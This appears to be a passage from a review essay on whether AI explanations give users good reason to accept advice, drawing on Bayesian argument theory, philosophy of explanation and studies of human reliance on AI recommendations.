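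*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) treats an argument as a claim plus evidence for it. The argument's strength depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is weak on both counts, because ghosts were unlikely to begin with and we have no test that would reliably show whether they exist. "This drug is safe, because fifty trials found no side effects" has the same form, but it is a good argument if the trials would have picked up side effects. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends this into a general account of why arguments of the same form can differ in strength.

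AI explanations often cite what the system did not find. Suppose an AI clears an X-ray "because it found no sign of a fracture", and one in ten such patients has a fracture. If the system detects 95% of fractures and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the patient has no fracture rises from 90% to more than 99%. If it detects only 20% of them, the chance rises to just 92%. The explanation is the same in both cases, so a doctor learns less from reading it carefully than from knowing how many fractures the system misses.

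Hahn, Harris and Corner extended the Bayesian approach to include who is making the argument. In the Bayesian account, source and content are both evidence, and both go into the same likelihood ratio. Psychologists of persuasion have usually assigned them to two different mental routes, with people who think hard examining the content and others relying on the source. The shortcut view is based on the same division, which makes judging by the source look lazy.

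The calculation has two branches. If the source is reliable, what it reports depends on the truth. If not, the report is at least partly noise. The probability of getting a particular report when the claim is true is

P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable),

and the same formula with "false" in place of "true" gives the other half of the ratio. Because the formula multiplies content by reliability, a strong argument should gain more from a good source than a weak argument does. It also follows that a doubtful source can move a rational listener only so far.

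Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI's explanations respond to the facts of the case, and a 40% chance that it would write something convincing whatever the facts. Suppose the AI then gives the best possible argument, one that a responsive system would produce for every right answer and never for a wrong one. The probability of seeing that argument is 1 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, a ratio of 2.5. When the user and the AI disagree, seeing the argument raises the AI's chance of being right from 63% to 81%. No argument from this system could raise it further, however convincing it looked.

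Hahn and colleagues tested whether people's intuitions follow this pattern. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug was safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty, and came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email from an "exciting news" address. The students rated how convinced the listener ought to be. Both the source and the evidence made a large difference, and strong evidence from a good source raised the ratings by more than the sum of the two separate effects (p < .01), as the formula predicts.

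This gives some support to the view that people can weigh arguments sensibly, but the task differed from taking AI advice. The students said how convinced *someone else* should be, which Hahn and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what would convince the students themselves. The dialogues also made the source's quality obvious, whereas a user of an unfamiliar AI has to guess at it.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, give a reason to expect some competence here. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and others may mislead them by accident or on purpose. Without protection against this, listeners would stop benefiting from communication. Sperber and colleagues therefore propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which assess both how trustworthy a speaker is and how good the information is. These two assessments correspond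 roughly to the system-level and answer-level inferences.

If the vigilance account is right, people do not simply agree with whatever comes with a "because". But vigilance can still fail when the cues it relies on stop being informative. Someone who has learned from human conversation that people who give fluent, specific reasons tend to be knowledgeable may apply the same rule to software, even when its fluency and specificity are not signs of knowledge.

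Mercier suggests in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that people's biases make their reasoning hazardous when they reason alone, but can amount to a sensible division of labour when they argue with others. Each person can make the best case for their own side and leave the other to find its faults. When an AI argues for its own recommendation, the user has to look for the faults, and the meals experiment suggests that users often don't.

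### Does it matter that the answer would explain the facts?

So far, "convincing" has meant whatever about an explanation persuades the user. Often, users are persuaded because the AI's answer would explain the facts. For example, an AI might suggest pneumonia and point out that it would account for the patient's fever, cough and shadowed X-ray. Philosophers call inferring "this is probably true" from "this would best explain the facts" *inference to the best explanation*. They disagree about whether an answer's ability to explain the facts is a reason to believe it beyond the support the facts already give it.

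Roche and Sober argue in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* that learning that a hypothesis would explain an observation gives you no further reason to believe the hypothesis. Suppose you have studied many people who got lung cancer after 50 and found that a large share had smoked heavily. You then hear that someone else got lung cancer after 50, and you use that share to estimate the chance that he smoked heavily. Now someone tells you that if he did, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober say this shouldn't make you more confident that he smoked heavily, because it doesn't change the share of heavy smokers among such patients. That share would have been the same if the statistician R. A. Fisher had been right that a gene causes both the craving for cigarettes and the cancer, in which case smoking would not explain the cancer.

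In symbols, let *H* be the hypothesis (he smoked), *O* the observation (he got cancer), and *E* the statement that *H* would explain *O* if both were true. Their thesis is that

P(*H* | *O* and *E*) = P(*H* | *O*).

The observation *O* "screens off" the explanatory fact *E*, so once you know *O*, learning *E* should not change your confidence. They apply this to especially satisfying explanations as well as ordinary ones. By the same reasoning, a doctor who knows that 70% of patients with this fever, cough and X-ray have pneumonia should still be 70% confident in that diagnosis after reading the AI's explanation, however neatly it connects the symptoms.

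McCain and Poston disagree in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*. One of their arguments is that an explanation can make a belief more *resilient* to later evidence. In their example, Sally and Tom draw ten balls at random from an urn and get five blue and five red. Both put the chance of blue on the next draw at 50%, but Sally also knows that the balls explode unless there are equal numbers of each colour. If the next ten draws all come up blue, Tom should change his estimate but Sally shouldn't, even though her explanation made no difference to her confidence at first.

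Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, reply that Sally's advantage comes from knowing about the explosions, and that the further fact that this explains the draws adds nothing to it. McCain and Poston answer that knowing about the explosions just *is* having the explanation, and that Roche and Sober need an argument for separating the two.

The dispute also depends on how much the reasoner already knows. Roche and Sober assume, as is usual in Bayesian theory, that a rational person has already worked out every logical and mathematical consequence of their beliefs. They accept that without this assumption, an explanation can raise someone's confidence by revealing a logical connection they had missed, but in their view the evidence is then the connection. McCain and Poston think that having an explanation often consists in grasping such a connection. They say that the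 screening-off test only rules out "counting the same facts twice".

Other philosophers have sided with McCain and Poston. In *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, Climenhaga argues that the equation fails even in the smoking case, because cancer is evidence of smoking only if there is an explanatory connection between the two. In *Confirmation by Explanation*, Tešić, Eva and Hartmann (2017) set out conditions under which explanatory considerations make a hypothesis significantly more probable. Lange (2023) argues in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* that explanatory power can count through a person's background opinions. For example, someone might have found that hypotheses that explain a lot tend to be true in their field. Roche and Sober have defended their thesis against an earlier version of Lange's criticism and proposed stronger versions of it.

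This dispute matters less for users of AI advice than one might expect. Real users have not worked out every consequence of what they know, and both sides agree that such people can learn from an explanation. A doctor who had not noticed the shadow on the X-ray, or had not realised that it fits pneumonia, has good reason to become more confident when the explanation points this out. Both sides would also object if a doctor who had already taken all three symptoms into account became more confident because the explanation was so coherent, since that would count the symptoms twice.

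Roche and Sober also give an example that supports the system-level inference. If people in red vests happened to give right answers more often than other people, a red vest would be evidence that its wearer's answer was right. A cue can make an answer worth following without being a *reason* for it, as long as the cue is correlated with right answers and remains so.

### Reasons as a signal

One argument is that good reasons tend to go with right answers because they are harder to produce for false claims. Economists call an action a *signal* when people can infer a fact from it because the action would have been harder to perform if the fact were false.

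A hypothetical financial adviser gains $100 whenever a client believes her. Writing up a proper case takes $20 worth of her time, whether or not she believes the claim. But if the claim is false, there is a one-in-ten chance that the client finds out and takes away $2,000 worth of business, an expected loss of $200. She therefore expects to gain $80 by making a case for a claim she believes, but to lose $120 by making one for a claim she knows is false. This means the client can learn something from her making a case at all, even without following the details.

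If an adviser did not risk losing business, she would benefit from arguing for every recommendation, good or bad. Her reasons would be as well written as before, but she would be equally likely to give them whether her advice was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. The argument therefore supports trusting accountable human advisers, but gives a client little reason to trust a salesman who will never see them again.

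Even at its best, this signal protects clients better against lies than against honest mistakes, because an adviser who sincerely believes something false has no reason to hold back. But people who try to write down their reasons sometimes find that they have none, and then they drop the claim or admit that they are guessing. This keeps some wrong advice from reaching clients, which makes the reasoned advice they do receive a little better.

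A language model can easily write a fluent case for either side of most questions, and it does not lose a client when someone finds a mistake. Its developer might, but the developer doesn't decide what the model writes in each case. If the system picks an answer and then always produces a rationale for it, a lack of good reasons also wouldn't stop it from giving the advice.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) models an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener. In one example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she has just been in Rome. Bob can infer that Rome was sunny and that she spent time outdoors, although she said neither. In the simplest version of the model, the listener takes the message to be true and rules out every possibility that conflicts with it. A more sophisticated listener also considers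 why the speaker chose this message over others. Bob's inference is good if Alice chose her answer to inform him, but if she would have said "Rome" whatever the truth, he has learned nothing about the weather there.

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, built an advisor of this kind. They had ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old, write arguments for and against ten statements about health, then showed people only one side. The 300 American participants rated how sure they were that each statement was true or false, before and after seeing the advice. The advice was wrong for five of the ten statements. One group saw only a verdict, a second saw a verdict with a plausible argument, and a third saw a verdict with a poor argument, which could be vague, irrelevant or support the opposite conclusion.

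Averaged across the statements, 58% of people moved towards the AI's answer when it gave a bare verdict, 60% when it added a poor argument and 69% when it added a plausible one. People therefore responded to the quality of the reasons, which counts against the idea that they will accept any reason. But plausible arguments had a larger effect when the advice was wrong. Compared with a bare verdict, they raised the share who moved from 55% to 72% when the advice was wrong, and from 60% to 66% when it was right. With only five statements of each kind, one or two unusually persuasive arguments could account for the difference. Still, there is no sign that the plausible arguments helped people tell right advice from wrong. On three of the wrong-advice statements, the average rating was on the correct side before the advice, and the plausible arguments moved all three to the incorrect side.

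People's trust in the system was only weakly related to how far they changed their minds, and the relation was weaker still in the group that saw plausible arguments. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on a system's reputation when its reasons are missing or bad, and judge the reasons on their merits when they seem good. That would be a sensible way to decide when to judge the system and when to judge the answer, but it failed here because how good the reasons looked had little to do with whether the answer was true.

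The signalling argument does not imply that every explanation from a language model is worthless. The researchers asked for arguments on both sides, which a system in ordinary use might not produce, and a false answer may be harder to defend in some subjects than in others. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a false statement has no valid proof. A proof that survives checking is therefore excellent evidence no matter who or what wrote it, how little effort the writing took, or whether the author was honest or feared exposure. But someone has to check the steps, because a reader who skips them can hardly tell a valid proof from a fluent imitation.

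## Do explanations differ when the AI is wrong, and do people notice?

Few explanations are proofs that a user can check step by step. An explanation can still be good evidence if it has a feature that is more common with right answers than with wrong ones, and the user responds to that feature rather than to some other one. An explanation with such a feature is a *diagnostic explanation*.

Suppose an AI cites a specific fact from the case in 80% of its explanations for right answers and 40% of those for wrong ones, but uses technical vocabulary in 70% of both. A user who follows the advice when the explanation cites a fact will do better than one who follows it when the explanation sounds technical. Both may read every word and will say they found the explanation convincing, but only the first user is making a reasonable inference by agreeing.

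### Do people trust the features that go with right answers?

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets of features directly. The researchers ran two tournaments of quizbowl, a team trivia game, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each bonus question, a human team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. The agents wrote their own explanations, including those for wrong answers.

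The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation. Software measured features such as length, the number of quotation marks and the number of words shared with the question. GPT-4o, a language model, rated eight subtler qualities, such as whether the reasoning was coherent. The researchers then tested how well each feature, on its own, predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two AI answers the team would choose.

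| Best predictors of a right answer | Accuracy | Best predictors of the team's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | 76% | Contains quotation marks | 70% |
| Citing specific clues as evidence | 74% | Similar in meaning to the question | 66% |
| Coherent reasoning | 72% | Shares words with the question | 63% |

Citing specific clues was the only feature that ranked high as a predictor of both correctness and the teams' choices. GPT-4o's ratings predicted correctness best, but they mostly did no better than chance at predicting the teams' choices. Quotation marks and shared words were only weak signs of a correct answer.

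For several reasons, the table is weaker evidence against the reasonable-inference view than it first appears. The agents were right about 59% of the time, so always predicting "right" would have scored 59%, and 76% is a moderate improvement on that. GPT-4o can also answer many trivia questions, and a rater who knows the answer will easily find a misunderstanding in the explanation for a wrong answer. Some of the 76% may therefore reflect knowledge that a player who needs help doesn't have.

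The players' cues may also have been less superficial than they look. An explanation that cites a clue will usually repeat the clue's words, often in quotation marks. A player in a hurry could sensibly treat quotation marks as a rough sign that the AI had used the question. This would mislead them mainly when an agent quoted the question without reasoning from it. In one round, an agent backed the team's own guess with 95% confidence, and the other agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player preferred the second agent's citation because it came from the question, and the team switched to that agent's answer, which was correct.

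The analysis shows which explanations came with the chosen answers, but not why teams chose them. One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched recordings of the games and noted what teams seemed to base their answers on. Of 307 revised answers where the agents disagreed and at least one available answer was right, teams relied on their own knowledge in 75% and on an explanation in about 10%. They were right in 83% of the roughly 30 cases where they relied on an explanation, compared with 55% of the 11 cases where they relied on a confidence score. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the explanations badly misled teams.

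### How often did the explanations mislead the teams?

The teams were right on 42.8% of the questions before they saw the agents' answers and on 81.7% afterwards, which is higher than the 77.6% someone would have scored by always picking a right AI answer when there was one. Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the 666 cases where they had started out right. In the 998 cases where they had started out wrong and an agent offered the right answer, they failed to take it 3.9% of the time. These two counts add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions, so the rates are best treated as approximate.

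The 1.7% is also much less impressive than it sounds, because at least one agent supported the team's right answer in 604 of the 666 cases. In the other 62, neither agent agreed, and teams gave up their right answer in eight (12.9%). Most of the missed help also came when an agent agreed with the team. In 31 cases, one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and teams missed the right answer in 64.5% of them, compared with 2.0% of the remaining 967 cases.

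Teams therefore seem to have made most of their mistakes by counting votes. Agreement was a useful sign here, but a team that gives a lot of weight to an agent's agreement will find it hard to notice when the other agent has the better explanation.

When the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Some of this improvement must come from learning which agents were good, because teams chose their own agents before each round or game and tended to pick the stronger ones. The tournament also gave players the experience of right and wrong answers that users need to learn which cues to trust. The players were experts in a field they loved and often had a good idea of the answer already.

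### What happens when wrong answers get equally good explanations?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested people who knew much less about the questions. They chose 12 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the participants in a pilot had answered each one correctly. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right. In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Participants got no feedback.

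The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answer. The last row shows their average accuracy over all questions, half of which Theta answered correctly.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted right advice** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Accepted wrong advice** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| **Right answers overall** | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

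Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice, but the increase was smaller for wrong advice. This difference is not good evidence that people noticed the bad explanations, because acceptance of wrong advice had less room to rise. Even without explanations, people accepted wrong advice more often than right advice, since the researchers had chosen questions where the wrong answer looked more plausible.

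On a seven-point scale, people rated how well Theta's response justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. These readers' ratings therefore gave no indication of whether the answer was correct. People were also more confident in their final answers when they had seen an explanation, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Some participants treated the absence of an explanation as a warning. In written comments, 28 people said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. But the researchers had assigned explanations at random, so a missing one was not evidence that the advice was wrong.

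### Do people notice contradictions?

Readers could have found one useful difference by examining the text. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, Theta's explanation on the Brazil question included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half.

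Kim and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanations were contradictory and 83.3% of the time when they were consistent (p = .002). So some people noticed the contradictions, and 19 wrote that they had gone against the AI because it had contradicted itself.

Most people accepted the answer anyway. If the whole drop came from readers who spotted a contradiction and rejected the advice, only about one reader in six did so. The researchers had judged these contradictions easy enough for most people to notice, since the explanations were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. But the comparison rests on three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in ways unrelated to contradictions.

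Sources gave users another way to find errors, and they were the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong advice while raising acceptance of right advice. But people opened at least one link only 26% of the time when links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. People who clicked may already have been more suspicious or careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the researchers had found the sources relevant and generally accurate.

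With both sources and an explanation, acceptance of wrong advice went back up to 76.9%. A fluent summary may have made the sources seem less necessary, although people who had one clicked on the sources only slightly less often.

### What if the evidence is on the same screen?

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach. In their study, 208 people used an AI fact-checker on eight claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. They could click to open, on the same screen, two documents that the AI had used. One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, which quoted or summarised the documents. Another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

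This time, people told right advice from wrong fairly well. They used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. But explanations had no measurable effect on how well they did this.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used a right verdict** | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| **Used a wrong verdict** | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

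The groups did not differ significantly, and there was no significant interaction between explanations and whether the AI was right. Participants said they had used the AI's explanation in 55.5% of decisions when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong, a significant difference. This does not establish that people rely more on sound explanations, because the figures are self-reports of what went into a decision, not acceptance rates, and they include the control group, whose "explanation" only restated the verdict. Someone who has just accepted a verdict may also be more inclined to say the explanation helped.

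Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more often than anything else, and only three never opened one. By comparison, people opened a link from Theta on 26% of occasions. The documents were easier to reach, and the fact-checking task may have seemed more serious. However, only 55% to 57% of participants in the two groups with explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the control group.

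Reading less did no visible harm in this experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations which quote the evidence make it easier to see when an AI has misread it, and one participant wrote that they could "spot errors in the AI's logic". That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that the documents caused people's good judgement. The option to do more research also made it easy to be cautious. People with a vague doubt about the fact-checker could ask for more information without penalty, whereas those with a vague doubt about Theta's answer had to commit to the opposite one.

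### Do written reasons stop people overriding bad advice?

Many real decisions have no document that settles the matter. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, examines one of them, the screening of proposals for a social-impact competition. According to a UMass seminar abstract, 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 health proposals in 2024, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

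Lane and colleagues found that adding rationales to the AI's recommendations made screeners follow it more but did not improve their decisions. Screeners followed it most when the rationale was persuasive and its judgements on different criteria fitted together. The researchers suggest that people used this coherence as a shortcut. This differs from responding to the mere presence of reasons, because screeners have to read a rationale to find it coherent. The shortcut fails if bad recommendations come with equally coherent rationales.

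The harm seems to have come mostly from advice to reject proposals. The press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener rightly goes against the AI. Screeners with rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's view is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't establish which ideas would have succeeded, so "wrong" has a weaker meaning here than in a trivia game.

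The researchers attribute this to persuasive text taking the place of independent checking. Rollwagen and colleagues said much the same about the hospital staff in their study. Four of the staff linked the explanations to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice, although acceptance did not rise.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account of the screening experiment, used mouse movements to measure how much attention screeners paid to the AI's advice. Those who engaged more deeply with its advice to fail a proposal on objective criteria overrode it *more* often, especially when it came with a rationale. Both findings could be true if rationales make most people less likely to override the AI but give the few who study them something specific to disagree with. But people may also spend longer on a recommendation because they already disagree with it.

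### Can people judge a system's abilities from its explanations?

A user may also read explanations to learn what a system can and can't do, and then decide when to trust it. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this. The researchers asked several small AI systems, some built on GPT-2, questions about pictures, and created a simple defect by giving the systems some of the pictures in greyscale instead of colour. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour and did not know that some had been changed to greyscale for the systems. Half of the participants saw only the system's answer, and half also saw an explanation.

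The researchers chose pictures that each system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, the system's general competence and its ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials and to understand the scene. If explanations help people see what a system lacks, they should have lowered ratings of its colour recognition on the greyscale pictures, or at least not raised them.

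Explanations raised the average ratings of colour recognition on these pictures. Across the systems and picture sets, the averages ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. Ratings of every other ability rose too. One reason colour ratings rose is that the systems kept mentioning colours they had no access to, which made the explanations look like the work of a system that could see colour. A system can guess that trees are green, and it can take the word "yellow" from a question about yellow objects.

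The title overstates the result slightly. All these ratings were low, since participants could see that the answers were wrong, and far below the ratings for colour pictures. Participants may even have been right to give higher ratings for shapes, because the researchers had not damaged the systems' ability to recognise shapes. Participants needed to single out colour as the problem.

The results on that measure differ between the two sets of pictures. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, the average gap between the shape and colour ratings grew from about 0.4 points without explanations to about 0.8 with them. For photographs, it shrank from about 0.4 to 0.3. So explanations may have helped people locate the defect in the simple scenes, even though they also made the systems seem better at everything. Overall, Sieker and colleagues found only weak evidence that explanations improved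 people's diagnosis. The experiment measured only opinions of the systems, so it does not show whether the higher ratings would have led anyone to follow bad advice.

### When is the inference well founded?

The contradictions in Theta's explanations make it possible to estimate how much a user gains from reading an explanation. Take the earlier case of a user and an AI who disagree, where the AI has a 63% chance of being right. Suppose that, as with Theta, a quarter of the AI's explanations for wrong answers contain contradictions and none of its explanations for right answers do. A user who always spots contradictions and finds none should raise the 63% to 70%. A user who spots only one in six and finds none in the same explanation should raise it only to 64%, because someone who misses most contradictions would usually find none even if the explanation contained one.

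The inference therefore depends on the user's skill as well as on the explanation. A quizbowl expert who sees an agent misread a clue has good reason to reject its answer, and some reason to trust an explanation in which every clue fits. Someone who knows nothing about the subject may find both explanations equally convincing, as Theta's users did, and then neither explanation gives them a reason to become more confident.

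Feedback can help people learn which features of an explanation to trust, but those features may not stay reliable. Kim and colleagues point out that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and that developers often train language models on people's preferences. If people also prefer quotation marks or a confident summary of the evidence, training can make these more common in explanations for both right and wrong answers. Cues that were once useful would then stop being useful, and users without feedback would have no way to find out. Contradictions and misquoted evidence are more reliable cues, because each is an error in the argument itself. But if a model makes fewer of these errors while still giving wrong answers, even careful readers will have fewer signs that something is wrong.

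## Can it be rational to accept advice without checking it?

Most of Theta's users never opened a source, although they could have caught more of its mistakes by doing so. Reading a source takes time, and someone with hundreds of questions to answer may reasonably decide that the time is worth more than a few extra right answers. On this view, a sensible user accepts some wrong advice because the *verification cost*, the time and effort needed to check a recommendation, is too high.

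### When is the effort worth it?

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a choice between two actions. The user can accept the AI's answer at no cost, or work the case out alone at a cost in effort of *e*. Either way, a right answer earns *R* and a wrong one loses *L*. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right, and *h* the user's chance after doing the work. The expected payoffs are

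accept: *aR* − (1 − *a*)*L*

work it out: *hR* − (1 − *h*)*L* − *e*.

Accepting is at least as good when the first payoff is no smaller than the second. A term of −*L* appears in both and cancels, which leaves *a*(*R* + *L*) ≥ *h*(*R* + *L*) − *e*. Dividing by *R* + *L* gives

*a* ≥ *h* − *e*/(*R* + *L*).

A user should sometimes accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because doing so saves effort. The largest accuracy gap they should tolerate is the effort saved divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision.

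Suppose a user is right 85% of the time after careful work and the AI is right 80% of the time. A right answer gains 1 unit, a wrong answer loses 1, and the effort of doing the work is equivalent to losing 0.2. The user should then accept the AI's advice because its accuracy is above the threshold of 0.85 − 0.2/2 = 0.75. Over 100 cases, they will accept 20 wrong answers, five more than they would give working alone. They lose 10 units on those five mistakes, because each turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, but save 20 units of effort. If the reward and penalty were both 3, the threshold would rise to about 0.82 and the user should do the work.

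This user shows overreliance by benchmark if we score the ideal user on accuracy alone, but accepts the right amount of advice if we also count effort. Holstein and colleagues call this behavior overreliance, but they blame the way the task rewards people, since a perfectly rational and fully informed user would do the same.

Real users have a third option, which is to check the advice and redo the task only if they find a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this option in their model. If a check catches a share *d* of the AI's errors, it is worth making when it costs less than

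(1 − *a*) × *d* × [*h*(*R* + *L*) − *e*].

The first two terms give the chance that the check finds an error, and the bracket gives what the user gains by redoing the task. The formula assumes that checks raise no false alarms and that the user does as well on the AI's errors as on other cases. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.3 × *d*. A perfect check is worth up to 0.3 units of effort, but a check that catches one error in six is worth only 0.05. Readers who expect to miss most of the mistakes in an explanation therefore have little reason to read it.

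### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with mazes in five studies with 731 people in total. Online participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilots, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route from the start to the exit, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main task without it.

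The first study varied the size of the maze. On a 10×10 grid, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. The researchers had predicted this, because a small maze takes little effort to solve. They expected highlighting to reduce acceptance of wrong advice on a 25×25 grid but found no clear reduction. On a 50×50 grid, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice, as predicted, and improved accuracy in an exploratory analysis.

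The second study made the explanation harder to use. A new group got the route in words ("left, up, right…") and had to trace it themselves. On medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the highlighted route. They did not accept more than people who got no explanation, which counts against the idea that people agree merely because they are given reasons.

The third study made mistakes obvious. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a route that stopped when it hit a wall, and 15 saw a route that turned blue after crossing one. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer, but each person saw only three, and the colour let them spot errors without checking the route themselves. A real system that could detect when its route crossed a wall would not recommend that route.

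In the fourth study, 114 people did hard mazes for one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted less wrong advice when the pay was higher. This fits the cost-benefit argument well, because the higher pay did not make the mistakes easier to see.

We can estimate how much more these participants could expect to earn by checking the AI's answers. Their basic pay came to 20 cents a minute. The AI was wrong slightly more often in this study, on four of the 16 mazes. Based on the pilot figures, participants would have been 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right if they solved a maze from scratch than if they accepted the AI's answer. Even at the higher bonus of 50 cents a maze, that is worth only about 4 cents, or 13 seconds' pay. Tracing a highlighted route to catch every mistake was worth up to 10 cents a maze at the higher bonus and about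 a fifth of a cent at the lower one. So for someone who cared only about money, the bonus could make it worth checking a route but probably not worth solving a hard maze alone. The paper reports the effect of the bonus for people with and without routes together, so it doesn't show whether the two groups differed in this way.

The fifth study measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning less for one with an explanation. The lower offer fell each time they took it and rose each time they refused. By this measure, a highlighted route was worth about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more than a written route. On medium mazes, 19 credits came to about 2 cents.

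Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. The first three studies also fit the simpler explanation that people notice a line through a wall more often than a wrong turn in a list of words, however hard they mean to try. The effect of payment is harder to explain that way.

The researchers also use their framework to account for why explanations did not help in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They suggest that judging reviews was too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and that the explanations for the law school questions were too hard to follow. This may be right, but nobody separately measured the effort of doing the tasks and the effort of following the explanations. Without those measurements, researchers could fit almost any null result to the framework by deciding afterward that the task was too easy or the explanation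 too hard.

The cost-benefit argument does not explain why explanations sometimes *raise* acceptance of wrong advice. If an explanation is no easier to check than the task itself, it leaves every term in the inequality unchanged, so acceptance should stay the same. If acceptance rises, the explanation has probably made the AI seem more accurate, and saving effort cannot justify that impression or greater confidence in the advice. The user in the worked example does well to accept the advice, but should still think it has a one in five chance of being wrong.

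### Do explanations help only when people can check the answer?

A highlighted route helps because it is much easier to check than to find. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's answer. It compares tasks with easily checked answers to a class of computer science problems whose solutions can take an extremely long time to find but are quick to check.

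Most explanations in the literature don't let people verify the AI's advice. For example, if an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists his age and previous arrests as the main factors, the list describes how the AI reached its prediction, but a judge can't use it to confirm that the prediction is true. No explanation could fully confirm it, because the outcome also depends on things that haven't happened yet.

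Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. The explanations did so in five, including the mazes and two sets of factual questions, and in all five, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw the AI's answers and confidence without explanations.

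The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which makes a yes-or-no classification harder to apply. Showing 90% of a route to an exit might save the user enough effort to help. Showing a complete route would not help much if the question were which exit is *nearest*, because the user would still need to compare it with the routes to the other exits. If the route shown crosses a wall, the user learns only that this route is bad, because another route to the same exit might exist.

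Making an answer checkable also doesn't make people check it, as the unopened links under Theta's answers showed. And "only" is too strong if an explanation can make an answer more or less probable without settling it, an objection decision theorists have developed. Still, the claim gives designers a useful test, and few current methods pass it. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos suggested that researchers may need to build explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task does.

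### How much checking is enough?

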